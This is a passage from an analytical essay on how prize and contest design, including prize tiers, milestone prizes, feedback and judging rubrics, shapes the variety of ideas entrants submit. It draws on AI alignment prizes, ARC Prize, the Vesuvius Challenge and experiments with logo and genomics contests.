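But entrants can also anticipate that a funder wants disagreement. An essay that supported the funder's opinions was unlikely to change them, so people had a reason to argue against them. The FTX Future Fund had made this incentive more explicit by offering prizes for shifting its published probabilities. A contest like this can collect many different arguments, but they will mostly be about what the funder already believes. Someone with a new idea for training a safer model would have had little reason to enter.

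OpenAI's 2025 red-teaming contest on Kaggle offered $500,000 for previously unreported flaws in the open model gpt-oss-20b, with experts from OpenAI and other laboratories as judges. Such flaws are easier to check, because a judge can confirm them by running the model and can check for novelty by looking at earlier reports. This should leave less room for bias against strange ideas, because a strange attack that works is hard to dismiss. Entries can still converge, since many people can find the same unreported flaw in the same month.

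### The cost of reading

Expert judging takes a lot of time. In September 2026 Apart Research, which organises short AI safety research contests, held a three-day sprint on responding to AI incidents with the French organisation CeSIA. Schipper (2026) describes judging it in *Eight reports, one bar*. The sprint received 234 entries, and the organisers estimated that each report would take 20 to 30 minutes to judge, including written feedback. Judging every entry once would therefore take 78 to 117 hours. Giving each entry 14 judges, as the medical school did, would take more than 1,000 hours.

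Apart asked judges for three separate scores from 1 to 5:

- Impact Potential & Innovation
- Execution Quality
- Presentation & Clarity

A 3 meant "solid hackathon work", and Apart expected no more than about 5 to 10 percent of projects to earn a 5 on any one criterion. Stating the expected share is useful because judges can check their own marks against it. Combining impact with innovation in one score is more questionable, because a new idea of doubtful importance and a familiar idea of obvious importance could both get a 3, and nobody could tell them apart from the scores.

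Schipper read seven reports in one evening and the eighth the next day, then ran a short program to compare the first four with the last four:

| Criterion | First four | Last four | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact and innovation | 2.50 | 3.00 | +0.50 |
| Execution | 2.25 | 2.50 | +0.25 |
| Presentation | 2.50 | 3.25 | +0.75 |

Each half had only four reports, so a change of 0.75 is three points in total, and the later reports could simply have been better written. But Schipper reread the first four and decided that the marks for two of them were too harsh, so at least part of the drift was real.

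Drift like this is unfair, but it doesn't obviously favour familiar ideas, since a report on an unusual idea is as likely as any other to come first in the pile. The shortage of time is more worrying. A judge with 25 minutes can quickly follow a report that uses a known method, but may need most of that time just to understand one that uses an unfamiliar method. Entrants who realise this have a reason to choose an idea they can explain in a page.

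Schipper also noticed that a well-designed report can make its research seem better, and guarded against this by letting each question count towards only one score. Apart required a report to acknowledge its limitations to get a 3 for execution, so Schipper could score a confident, attractive report below 3 if it didn't.

### Making originality a criterion

An obvious remedy is to put originality in the rubric. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, for work on how AI systems treat one another and how they should, is judged on originality, usefulness, rigour, clarity and relevance. It opened in November 2026 with a first prize of $20,000. Entries are anonymous, and judges don't score their own students or recent co-authors.

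Whether this helps depends on how the judges combine the criteria, and Cambridge Digital Minds lists no weights. Suppose they simply add up marks out of five:

| | Familiar idea | New idea |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 2 | 5 |
| Usefulness | 4 | 3 |
| Rigour | 4 | 3 |
| Clarity | 4 | 3 |
| Relevance | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 17 |

A new idea can get full marks for originality and still lose to a familiar one if it scores a point lower on every other criterion. It may score lower because it has no established methods to rely on and its uses are harder to foresee. The panel can therefore prefer the familiar idea even though every judge values originality. A sponsor could avoid this by setting a minimum standard for the other criteria and ranking the entries that meet it by originality alone, but it might then choose a new idea that isn't very good.

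Anonymous entries protect unknown researchers from judges swayed by famous names. They don't do much for unfamiliar ideas, since the medical school's judges couldn't see the authors' names either. The organisers have also named three of the judges and recommended their own background paper, so entrants know whose opinions to study. But the paper also gives entrants a clear explanation of a new subject, which probably matters more for a prize meant to bring in people from other disciplines.

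### Prizes for finished work

Sponsors can also reward completed research. The Corrigibility Research Fund (2026) plans to award at least $200,000 in 2026 for research on corrigibility, the design of AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. About half is for grants and half for prizes recognising excellent work from that year.

A fund like this doesn't need contest entries, although researchers can email work they think deserves a prize. An unfamiliar idea should also have a better chance once there are results to judge, provided its author could afford to develop it without the prize.

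A prize for work completed before it was announced can still influence what people do next, if they expect the sponsor to offer it again. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a $10,000 prize will return next year, and a 20 percent chance of winning it if it does. The researcher's expected winnings are $1,000, which is unlikely to change anyone's plans for a year of research. If the sponsor had promised to run the prize for five years, with one chance to win each year, the expected winnings would be up to $10,000.

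The Alignment Prize had the same problem. In a comment on *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018), a reader objected that first prize had gone to a 67-page paper that was already in progress, so the money hadn't caused the work. The prize's funder replied that good alignment research should be reliably well paid, and that if judges tried to reward only work the prize had caused, every winner would have to pretend that it had caused theirs. In the discussion after the final round, when the prize had run for a little over a year, another reader argued that sponsors should commit to a prize for long enough that people start projects with it in mind.

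If a prize recurred, entrants would again try to anticipate what the judges want, especially if there were only one judge. The Corrigibility Research Fund has one manager, who explains in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* how he assesses applications and what sort of research he hopes to see. This openness helps applicants and is usually good practice, but researchers who want next year's money now know whose preferences they have to satisfy.

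## Do prize tiers and extra prizes bring in more varied ideas?

A sponsor with $15,000 can give it all to the best entry or divide it into prize tiers. Tiers by rank pay second place, third place and so on. Tiers by milestone pay for steps towards the goal while the contest is still open, as Netflix's Progress Prizes did. Tiers by kind of contribution offer separate prizes for different achievements, such as the highest score and the best paper.

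Extra prizes reward more entries, but they don't necessarily attract more varied ideas. A tenth-place prize, for example, may go to a weaker version of the first-place entry.

### One prize or ten

Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, tested prizes tiered by rank in a weekend contest they ran in Mexico with the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher. The 93 individuals and 39 teams who entered had 54 hours to build software that would give small clinics and laboratories access to expensive medical equipment.

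The researchers randomly assigned half the entrants to compete for a single $15,000 prize. In the other half, the top ten shared the same sum, from $6,000 for first place down to $600 each for fifth through tenth. Entrants learned which rule applied to them only when the contest began, so the rule couldn't affect who signed up.

Three judges scored each submission without knowing which group it came from. The researchers turned each judge's marks into ranks, with higher numbers for better entries, and averaged them:

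| | One prize | Ten prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 66 | 66 |
| Submissions | 22 | 20 |
| Average novelty rank | 3.21 | 2.61 |
| Average overall rank | 2.74 | 2.43 |

In Graff Zivin and Lyons's study, the single prize didn't discourage people from finishing. Its entries ranked 23 percent higher for novelty, but the overall difference could easily be chance.

The novelty result rests on 42 submissions. Going by the published standard errors, the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.2 points. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020) acknowledge in an early draft that they had planned for a sample about twice as large. Novelty was one of five criteria, and the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the other four. But it was the only criterion for which the researchers had a clear prediction beforehand, so they probably didn't choose to highlight it because of the result.

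The mix of teams and individuals who finished explains very little of the 0.60-point difference in novelty rank. Teams produced 14 of the 22 submissions under the single prize and 9 of the 20 under ten prizes, and their ideas were more novel on average. But if individuals and teams had each kept their average from the ten-prize group, the larger share of teams under the single prize would have raised the novelty rank by only 0.04 points.

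Graff Zivin and Lyons think the single prize encouraged people to take risks. Suppose an entrant can choose between a safe idea that is sure to come fourth and a strange one with a 10 percent chance of coming first and no chance of any other prize. Under the single prize, the safe idea earns nothing and the strange one earns $1,500 on average. With ten prizes, the safe idea earns $900 and the strange one earns $600 on average.

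If this is right, cautious people should have responded less to the single prize than bold people did. The early draft reported such a difference, but in the fuller version Graff Zivin and Lyons found no real difference: novelty was 25 percent higher under the single prize among bolder entrants and 22 percent higher among more cautious ones. With so few submissions, this is weak evidence either way.

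The ten prizes were also unusually easy to win. Only 20 people or teams in that group submitted anything, so half of them won money. In a contest with 1,000 submissions, tenth place would be nearly as hard to reach as first, so the extra prizes would presumably do less to encourage safe ideas.

A more basic limitation is that the judges compared each entry with products already on the market, not with the other entries. All 22 submissions under the single prize could have been new to Mexico and still shared one idea. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a single large prize makes people bolder, but it didn't measure whether their ideas differ more from one another.

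A small online experiment by Bol, LaViers and Sandvik suggests the same. They add in their summary, *how can contests motivate creativity*, that people offered ten small prizes spent less time on their ideas. In a review of prize research for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) concluded that winner-takes-all is probably better in a single contest.

### Who enters the next contest

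Many sponsors run more than one contest, and people who lose the first may not enter the second. Reto Hofstetter, John Zhang and Andreas Herrmann studied this in *Successive Open Innovation Contests and Incentives*. They invited the same people to two contests in a row. Half competed under winner-takes-all rules, while in the other half the top 20 shared the same total prize money.

In the first contest, winner-takes-all produced better ideas, which fits the results from Mexico. In the second, the group with 20 prizes did better. The researchers also analysed data from a real contest platform, where people tended to drop out between contests. Winning any prize made them more likely to return and to put in more creative effort, so the average and best entries both improved in later contests.

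These results don't conflict with the experiment in Mexico, which ended after one weekend. A single prize encourages people to take risks in the current contest, but it leaves nearly everyone with nothing. Suppose a contest has 20 very good entrants, and 70 percent of prizewinners enter the next contest, compared with 30 percent of the others. If all 20 win prizes, 14 of them will return, but if only one does, about six will.

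The AI Alignment Prize may have had this problem, since the same few people kept winning and entries dwindled. Smaller prizes for promising newcomers might have kept some of them entering.

Hofstetter and colleagues measured participation and quality, so their results don't show whether the people who returned had new ideas. The logo designers Gross studied tended to follow a five-star design with a near copy, and a contestant who wins $500 for an idea has a similar reason to submit a version of it next time.

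A sponsor can also add prizes but limit how many each participant can win. Simulations in *Prize Structure, Entry Limits, and the Design of Ideation Contests* (Kireyev, 2019), based on data from an advertising platform, suggest that this can improve the outcome. The limit stops a few strong entrants from collecting all the extra money, so more of it goes to people who might otherwise leave. But it also gives someone with several good ideas less reason to submit them all.

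### Paying for milestones

The Vesuvius Challenge began in March 2023 as a contest to read papyrus scrolls that the eruption of Mount Vesuvius burnt in AD 79. The scrolls are too fragile to unroll, so the organisers published detailed X-ray scans. Contestants had to trace the crumpled layers through a scan, flatten them digitally, and detect ink that is almost invisible because it is made of carbon, like the burnt papyrus.

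The main prize was $700,000 for recovering four passages of at least 140 characters each by the end of the year. A contestant who found a useful trick in May would have a strong reason to hide it until December. The organisers therefore added smaller progress prizes through the year and required their winners to publish their code or findings.

One of these prizes went to Casey Handmer, who had stared at the scans for hours and noticed a texture like cracked mud where there was ink. Luke Farritor, a student in Nebraska, saw Handmer's discovery and trained a machine-learning model to look for this "crackle". Youssef Nader, a doctoral student in Berlin, started from models that had won a Kaggle contest on loose fragments, where the ink was easier to see, and adapted them to the scrolls. In October 2023 both found the same word, "purple", and won prizes for the first letters.

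Farritor and Nader then joined Julian Schilliger, who had won earlier prizes for software that traces the papyrus layers, and the three won the main prize in early 2024. Like BellKor and its rivals in the Netflix Prize, they did better after combining their different methods.

The milestone prizes rewarded very different kinds of work. Someone could earn money by writing software for tracing papyrus, without recovering a single letter. But the prizes also revealed which method was working, which gave people less reason to try others. Once Farritor and Nader had published their code, other contestants could start from it instead of spending months on an alternative, and with a deadline approaching, most of them probably should have.

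Organizers who set milestone prizes have to guess which steps a solution will involve. When they offer one prize for tracing layers and another for finding ink, they assume that a solution will do these things separately. A contestant who wanted to find the text directly in the scan, without flattening anything, would have had no milestone to aim for until the first letters. This risk would be harder to justify in a field where nobody knows the steps, but it was reasonable for the scrolls because Brent Seales, a computer scientist who helped found the contest, had already shown that the separate steps worked on another ancient scroll.

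### Prizes for scores and prizes for papers

ARC Prize is a yearly contest that the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet founded in 2024. It is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center. The contest uses Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help much.

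ARC Prize pays both for the highest scores on hidden puzzles and for the best papers. Its 2026 *Paper Prize* rules require each paper to come with a working entry in the score contest, but that entry need not score well, so a researcher can still win a prize for a promising idea that doesn't yet solve many puzzles. The Netflix Prize had no comparable award for a new idea that neither scored well nor improved a team's blend of models.

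In 2024 a team called the ARChitects had the winning score, solving 53.5 percent of the first set of puzzles. They used test-time training, which adjusts a language model to each puzzle, using that puzzle's own examples, before it answers. The second-place paper was also about test-time training. The first-place paper combined two ways of solving a puzzle, writing a program and predicting the answer directly, and the third-place paper searched for a compressed representation of the rule. The winning papers were thus somewhat more varied than the top-scoring entries, but test-time training did well in both groups.

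The two sets of winners were further apart in 2025, when the contest moved to a harder set called ARC-AGI-2. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the top three in each:

| Place | Score prize | Paper prize |
|---|---|---|
| First | NVARC, 24.03%. Test-time training, with many artificially generated puzzles | Tiny Recursive Model, about 8%. A network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer |
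| Second | The ARChitects, 16.53%. A language model that fills in hidden parts of the grid and refines the result | SOAR. A language model that writes programs and learns from its own attempts |
| Third | MindsAI, 12.64%. Test-time training on many altered copies of each puzzle | CompressARC, about 4%. A very small network trained from scratch on a single puzzle |

(Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Large language models have billions of them.)

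The best paper described a model with about a third of the winning score. None of the eight papers that received money came from a team that won a score prize, so a score rule alone would not have paid for any of them. Four of the eight unpaid honourable mentions did come from such teams.

The paid papers were more varied than the top three score winners, but how much more depends on how finely one sorts them. Three of the eight papers use a language model to evolve better programs, and two train tiny networks from scratch. The other three use vector algebra, a network that updates each cell of the grid from its neighbours, and a language model with a long-term memory. That makes five families and a Herfindahl index of 0.25, the same as if the papers were split evenly among four families. The top three score winners form one family, or two if the ARChitects' new model counts as separate.

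This comparison favors the papers, because eight winners can belong to more families than three can. Chollet and colleagues group the Tiny Recursive Model with CompressARC, so the top three papers cover only two families. The score winners cover at least as many if counted generously. Chollet and colleagues also describe nearly everything in both tracks as a "refinement loop", in which a system keeps improving an answer using feedback, and by that definition almost all the winners had the same idea.

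The judges also chose the papers partly for their novelty, so they would probably have picked a varied set even if most of the 90 submissions had been alike. Some of the research would have happened without the prize. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that paying for papers gave money and attention to ideas that would have been far down a ranking by score.

Those ideas then reached the people competing on score. According to ARC Prize (2025), NVARC's winning entry combined an improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 method with components based on the Tiny Recursive Model. The paper track preserved an unusual idea long enough for the top team to use it, much as Netflix teams used weak models in their blends. NVARC's use of the ARChitects' method also shows how publication can make successive winners more alike, as when Sill began by copying BellKor.

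By 2026 the difference between the score and paper tracks had narrowed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the main prize's target since the contest began. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25 percent and won prizes in both tracks, which nobody had done in 2025. The prizes totalled roughly $450,000.

The contest also had a new part, ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI agent has to play unfamiliar games without being told the rules. The winning paper and one of the highest-scoring entries had a good deal in common. In the winning paper, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, a model has a complete record of what it has seen and done and can search that record with code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes the high-scoring entry, whose agents also write code and keep files of the rules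 they have confirmed and ruled out.

ARC-AGI-3 had milestone prizes in June and September, which may have contributed to entrants choosing agents that write code. According to ARC Prize, only one of the three June winners, Tufa Labs, had an agent that wrote code, while the other two had agents that picked each move directly. Tufa Labs later won the final contest with 72.56 percent. Prizewinners had to publish their work, so everyone could see in the summer that writing code did well. But agents that write code were widespread by then, and entrants might have chosen them anyway.

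A separate prize for ideas probably adds the most variety before anyone has a method that works. When scores are low, many different ideas fail to solve most puzzles, and a judge can find several of them interesting. Once one family of methods solves 90 percent of the puzzles, the paper explaining those methods is also likely to be among the most important of the year.

### Who could not win

ARC Prize's rules also exclude some approaches regardless of merit. Winners must release their code freely before they learn their official score on the private puzzles. Entries run on Kaggle's computers without internet access, so they can't use commercial models such as GPT or Claude.

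MindsAI had the best score in the 2024 contest, 55.5 percent, two points above the ARChitects, but it received no prize because it chose not to release its code, as the rules required. In 2025 it published and took third place. That year's provisional leaderboard on ARC Prize's website had the company Giotto.ai in first place with 27.08 percent, but it doesn't appear among the winners. ARC Prize gives no reason. The company may have declined to publish, or it may have scored worse on the final puzzles, as several other teams did.

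The ban on internet access excluded approaches that rely on models hosted online. In 2025 the company Poetiq ran one such model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in a refinement loop and scored 54 percent, more than double the winning entry's score. This cost about $30 per puzzle, compared with about $0.20 for the winner, NVARC. For all 120 private puzzles, the totals would be roughly $3,600 and $24. ARC Prize listed Poetiq's result on a separate leaderboard with no prize money.

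Excluding commercial models may well have increased the range of approaches. If entrants could have used any commercial model, many would probably have built on the same two or three, and a network with 7 million parameters would have looked even less competitive. The limit on computing power gives people a reason to look for methods that need little of it. A similar argument applies to the symbolic solver in Case and Danger, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, which uses no neural network. It solved 13.33 percent of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with NVARC's published program, it reached 31.53 percent on the 2026 leaderboard.

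The same limit also directs effort towards fitting large models onto small machines. Frieder's entry runs an open model with 176 billion parameters, and much of the work went into removing parts of it, storing its numbers with less precision and moving data out of the graphics card's memory. This is useful engineering but adds little to our understanding of how to solve an unfamiliar puzzle. Chollet and colleagues had already concluded after the 2025 contest that accuracy on these puzzles was mainly an engineering problem, while efficiency still needed new ideas.

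### Paying for changed minds

The FTX Future Fund used tiers of a stranger kind. The fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced in September 2022 that it would pay for essays that changed its opinions about AI. It published its own probabilities and set prizes by how far an essay moved them. For example, it thought there was a 15 percent chance that humanity would lose control of artificial general intelligence and suffer an existential catastrophe, assuming somebody built such a system by 2070. (Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do most of what people can.)

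| The essay moves the fund's 15 percent to | Prize |
|---|---|
| Below 7 percent or above 35 percent | $500,000 |
| Below 3 percent or above 75 percent | $1.5 million |

The fund promised smaller prizes of $15,000 to $50,000 for the most useful essays, whether or not they reached a threshold. An excellent essay that put the figure at 20 percent could therefore win at most one-tenth of what a more extreme one could.

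A writer who thinks the probability is 40 percent would win three times as much by persuading the fund that it is 75 percent. Arguing for 75 percent is therefore worth trying if the chance of persuading the fund is more than a third as high as it would be for 40 percent. The fund paid only if it was convinced, which gave some protection against wild claims. But the rule still gave writers a reason to leave out opposing evidence, which they could do without saying anything false.

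A better argument for the rule is that an essay must contain something very important to move a well-informed reader from 15 percent to 75 percent. If 15 percent fairly summarized the fund's evidence, honest new evidence could raise it to 75 percent at most one time in five, because otherwise the fund's estimate should already have been higher. A funder deciding how to spend hundreds of millions of dollars might reasonably pay $1.5 million for such an essay.

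The rule had mixed value for attracting varied ideas. Because it rewarded changes to the probability estimate in either direction, it should have attracted both people who thought the danger was exaggerated and people who thought the fund was complacent. It offered much less to someone who agreed with the 15 percent estimate but had a completely different reason for it. That could be a serious loss, because a new reason may suggest a new remedy even when the probability stays the same.

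FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned, and the fund never paid the prizes, so nobody fully found out how entrants would have responded. Open Philanthropy later ran a contest on similar questions without the thresholds and let judges pick the essays they found most valuable.

### Would a very large prize help?

People on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where alignment researchers discuss their work, have often suggested much larger prizes for solving alignment, sometimes as much as a billion dollars. The proposal appeals to them because the sponsor pays only for success, and a billion dollars is a small price for a solution that prevents a catastrophe. They also expect a huge sum to show famous mathematicians and computer scientists that serious people care about the problem, which might persuade some of them to spend a year on it. These newcomers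 would bring techniques that the few hundred people already in the field don't have.

The most common objection is that nobody knows how to tell whether an entry has solved the problem. A method might work on every existing system but fail on a more capable one, and the judges would have to decide before that system exists. A larger prize would also make mistakes more likely. Suppose a billion-dollar prize attracts 10,000 entries, one of which is right, and the judges wrongly accept only one in a thousand of the others. They would accept about ten wrong answers along with the right one. The Wolfskehl Prize also drew many wrong entries, but its judges agreed on what counted as a proof.

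Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, made a related argument in 2022 about paying brilliant people from other fields millions of dollars to switch. He thought they had succeeded in fields where people can quickly tell which results are good, and might not do as well without that feedback. On this view, outsiders would mostly solve an easier problem that resembled the real one. This seems too pessimistic about people's ability to learn, but the risk is real in a contest with a vague judging rule.

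A large prize for a complete solution would give people a reason to hide partial solutions, as in the Vesuvius Challenge before it added progress prizes. A funder could instead divide the money into many prizes for problems with a clear test. This would attract less publicity than one large prize, and the funder would have to know the steps toward the complete solution.

It is also unclear how much extra prize money would by itself increase submissions. ARC Prize roughly doubled its purse to $2 million in 2026, and the number of teams rose from 1,455 to 8,466, while paper submissions rose from 90 to 708. The larger purse may account for only a small part of these increases, because there were also two score contests instead of one, and AI had made it much easier to write both programs and papers.

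AI also changes who could win a billion dollars. Few universities could afford to run as many agents as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem, so the most likely winners of a very large alignment prize may now be the companies that build the most capable models. These companies already have commercial reasons to work on alignment, and if they use the same models, they might try many of the same things. A sponsor hoping to hear from an unknown mathematician could end up paying a company for research it would have done anyway.

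## Does feedback during a contest make entries more alike?

When a sponsor pays a milestone prize, the other entrants learn which method is working while they still have time to switch to it. Entrants can also learn about their chances from three kinds of feedback:

- Scores. An entrant sees a number or a star rating, often alongside everyone else's.
- Judges' comments. George Mason University (2023), describing research by Sanyal and Ye, contrasts a bare verdict that a design is not good with a remark such as "I prefer a green background", which hints at what the organiser wants.
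- Rivals' work. Entrants can open one another's entries and see how they were done.

A high score encourages an entrant to continue with the same idea, but it doesn't reveal other entrants' ideas. Showing entrants their rivals' work does reveal them, so this kind of feedback seems most likely to draw different people to one approach.

### Reading rivals' code

In the genomics contest, participants who could read one another's programs tried 19 approaches, compared with 27 among those who couldn't. Boudreau and Lakhani showed both groups scores and rankings because TopCoder insisted on it, so their experiment measures the effect of seeing code but not the effect of having a leaderboard.

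Of the 33 people in the open group who submitted a program, 30 looked at other people's programs, opening about 34 each on average. They did most of this in the first week and concentrated on early and high-scoring programs. After that, most people's scores rose together and stayed close to the current best. In the secret group, individual scores went up and down with no common pattern.

People in the open group partly replaced work with reading. They reported working an average of 10 hours, compared with 14 in the secret group, and submitted an average of 3.9 programs, compared with 6.9.

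The open group had far fewer programs, so it would probably have tried fewer approaches anyway. A fairer comparison is the chance that two programs picked at random from the same group use the same approach. That chance was about 9.6 percent in the secret group and 14 percent in the open group, based on the published Herfindahl indices and adjusted for the number of programs. The open group's programs seem to have been more alike, although a few prolific people could have shifted a figure based on 33 participants.

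Boudreau and Lakhani add that the open group converged on good approaches. They ranked each approach by the best score anyone achieved with it, and every program in the open group used one from the top half. This evidence is partly circular, because the open group produced the highest scores, which raised the rank of the approaches it used. The final scores are better evidence, and they show that sharing code greatly helped the leaders but not the typical entrant. The top tenth of entrants scored at least 94 in the open group and 47 in the secret group, while the median score was 11 in the open group and 13 in the secret group.

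The third group, which began sharing after a week, tried 25 approaches, almost as many as the secret group. Its best program scored 83, between the best scores of the other two groups, and its median score of 24 was the highest of the three. Boudreau and Lakhani tested each rule only once, so these differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that an initial period of secrecy preserves much of the variety even if entrants share their work later.

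### Looking at rivals' logos

Wooten and Ulrich (2015), in *The Impact of Visibility in Innovation Tournaments*, ran eight logo contests, each lasting a week, on two design websites. Designers could see every entry in four of the contests and only their own in the other four. To measure similarity, the researchers had 89 students sort printed logos into piles of similar designs. Each pair's similarity score was the share of students who put both logos in the same pile, out of those who could have.

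The average similarity score was 0.193 when designers could see the entries and 0.170 when they couldn't, a difference of about 14 percent. Nearly all the difference came from the first day, when new entries in contests with visible entries scored about 0.53 higher for similarity to earlier ones. For the rest of the week, the gap was only about 0.02. Wooten and Ulrich think this is because the first designers can borrow from only a few logos, whereas later ones have many different logos to start from.

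Visible entries also attracted about 12 more designers per contest, whereas visible code reduced participation in the genomics contest. One explanation is that the logo designers still competed for the whole prize, while the open group at TopCoder had to give half its prize money to people whose code the leaders had used. Rivals can also copy a program exactly and then speed it up, but an exact copy of a logo would presumably annoy the client. Wooten and Ulrich suggest that seeing examples makes it easier to get started. In a separate analysis of 44,582 contests on one of the websites, hiding the entries was associated with as large a drop in participation as a 23 percent cut in the prize.

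Newcomers who entered only once benefited most from seeing other entries, and tended to submit better logos if they had seen a good one. But designers who submitted repeatedly and already had a good logo improved more when they couldn't see anyone else's. Quality also varied more in contests that hid entries, which is useful to a sponsor who needs only one excellent design.

### Competing with a list of ideas

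People who see many rival ideas can submit less original ones, even without copying. Marketing researchers tested this in six contests on Atizo, a European website where companies ask the public for ideas. They showed each of 540 entrants either two or ten earlier ideas. Based on the companies' ratings, each person's best idea averaged 2.63 out of 7 for originality among those who had seen two ideas and 2.38 among those who had seen ten.

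In a follow-up, 400 people thought of unusual uses for a brick after seeing 5 or 50 suggestions from others. Half believed they were competing against those suggestions, and among them, people who saw 50 had less innovative best ideas than people who saw 5. The other half thought the suggestions were only examples, and seeing 50 did them no harm. Copying can't explain the difference, since only 34 of the 1,794 ideas were identical to one on the list. People who saw 50 competing ideas said they felt less free to express their own, apparently because they had to avoid so many.

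A later experiment changed how a contest website displayed earlier ideas. Entrants produced better ideas when they saw four chosen at random instead of the full list, and the best ideas when a moderator had grouped similar ones together. All these experiments rated ideas individually and didn't measure how much they differed from one another. Grouping might also widen the range of ideas, because entrants can quickly see which kinds are already common.

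The harm seems to depend on competition. *Why the ideas of others may be your secret innovation engine*, an article from the German business university KLU, reports that employees can become more innovative by evaluating other people's ideas, which they aren't trying to beat.

### What star ratings do

Clients rate logos at irregular times, so some designers submit their next logo just before a rating appears and others just after. This let Gross separate the effect of ratings from other influences by comparing what designers did with and without the rating. He used image-comparison software to measure how much each new logo resembled earlier ones.

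Designers who had received a top rating went on to produce logos that were more than twice as similar to their own earlier work as the logos of designers who had received only low ratings. Staying close to a top-rated design was sensible, because one five-star logo raised a designer's chance of winning as much as 10 four-star logos or 100 three-star ones did.

Designers can each refine a single idea without their entries becoming more alike. If 35 designers each receive five stars for a different logo and then produce near copies of their own, the contest will still have 35 ideas. Ratings on their own seem to reduce the number of ideas each person tries, which narrows the whole contest only if the designers started with similar ideas or the client gives high ratings to only one kind of idea.

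Gross explains the effect of competition by modeling a designer's choice between a safe variation and a risky new idea. In his model, each logo has a weight, and a designer's chance of winning is their logos' share of the total weight. Suppose a five-star logo has a weight of 100 and a four-star logo has a weight of 10, in line with his estimates. A designer with one five-star logo is competing for $300, and making another logo would take $25 worth of time. A variation is sure to add 100 to the designer's weight, while a new idea has an even chance of adding 500 or nothing.

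| Rivals' logos | Gain from a variation | Gain from a new idea | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with four stars | $30 | $27 | Variation |
| One with five stars | $50 | $54 | New idea |
| 25 with five stars | $11 | $23 | Stop |

A designer with weak rivals is already likely to win, so they have little to gain from risking a new design. The risk is worth taking against one equal rival, but against 25 such rivals even a brilliant logo would probably lose. Gross found the same pattern in the real contests, where designers were most original when they had roughly a 50 percent chance of winning.

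Ratings also affect who stays in a contest. Gross's *Performance feedback in competitive product development* studied 4,294 logo contests and found that feedback reduced participation but improved later submissions. It estimates that, on balance, feedback increased the number of high-quality designs.

### Accurate and random ratings

A sponsor who wants one outstanding entry might do better without accurate feedback. For *Idea Generation and the Role of Feedback*, Wooten and Ulrich (2017) ran six more logo contests and gave designers no feedback, random feedback, or daily feedback that closely matched the final ratings from a panel of consumers. The contests with accurate feedback had more participation and better entries on average. But their best entries were no better than those from the contests with random feedback or none, and may have been worse. Their entries also became more similar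 in quality over the week.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Gross, who counted all the high-quality designs, because a contest can produce many good logos without producing the best one. Six contests divided among three kinds of feedback are too few to settle the matter. Accurate ratings may have sent everyone towards what the panel already liked, while a designer who received a low rating by chance may have abandoned a decent logo and tried something new. Giving random ratings on purpose would still be a bad policy, since entrants would stop trusting the sponsor once they found out.

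Comments probably do more than ratings to make entries alike. A designer who receives two stars knows only that the client wants something else. If the client tells all the designers to use a green background, most of the next entries will have one. Telling only one designer should have a smaller effect.

Entrants can also infer what a sponsor wants from the ideas it selects. ESMT Berlin's *Businesses unintentionally discourage diverse ideas* describes research on outsiders who submit ideas to a company. When these contributors interacted with one another, they paid more attention to existing ideas and less to novel ones. The school suggests limiting this interaction and making the company's selections less visible, so that contributors are less influenced by what they think the company wants.

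### Hiding success and sharing the prize

Feedback can also affect whether people keep trying. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) studies contests for a goal that may be impossible. The sponsor has a fixed prize and needs only one success. Entrants learn from their own failures, and from each other's if the sponsor makes results public.

Using the Netflix Prize as an illustration, Halac and colleagues show that hiding successes and sharing the prize can work better than announcing the first success at once and giving the winner the whole prize. They also prove that changing only one of these rules is worse than changing neither. Sharing the prize makes success less valuable, and hiding a success makes other contestants worry that somebody has already won.

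Suppose two entrants compete for $100,000. There is a 50 percent chance that the problem has a solution, and if it does, each attempt has a 60 percent chance of finding it. An attempt costs $9,000. Both entrants try once and fail.

If the sponsor announces successes immediately, the silence tells each entrant that the other has failed too. Two failures reduce the chance that a solution exists to 14 percent. If the sponsor hides successes until the deadline, each entrant knows only about their own failure and puts the chance at 29 percent. A second attempt is then worth:

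| | First to succeed takes all | All who succeed share equally |
|---|---|---|
| Successes announced | $8,300 | $8,300 |
| Successes hidden | $6,900 | $9,900 |

(The $9,900 assumes that a rival who failed will also try again. The other figures assume that the rival won't, which makes them as high as possible.)

The second attempt is worth $9,000 only if successes are hidden and the prize is shared. Hiding successes keeps entrants more hopeful, and sharing the prize means that a rival's earlier success doesn't leave them with nothing. Under these rules, the sponsor has a 49 percent chance of getting a solution, compared with 42 percent when successes are announced and there is a single winner.

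If everyone knows that a solution exists, one entrant's failure gives the others no reason to give up. A second attempt would then be worth $42,000 if the contest announces success and pays a single winner, even if the rival also tries again. It would be worth only $34,800 if the contest hides success and splits the prize. So the case for hiding success is strongest when entrants doubt that anyone can solve the problem.

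Halac and colleagues' result is about whether entrants keep trying, not how varied their entries are. In the example, every attempt is of the same kind, so a rival's failure discourages everyone. If the two entrants were using unrelated approaches, a failure with one would be weaker evidence about the other and would discourage people less. Knowing which approach had failed could even help the next entrant choose a different one, and a sponsor who hides everything loses that benefit.

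### When sharing is worth the lost variety

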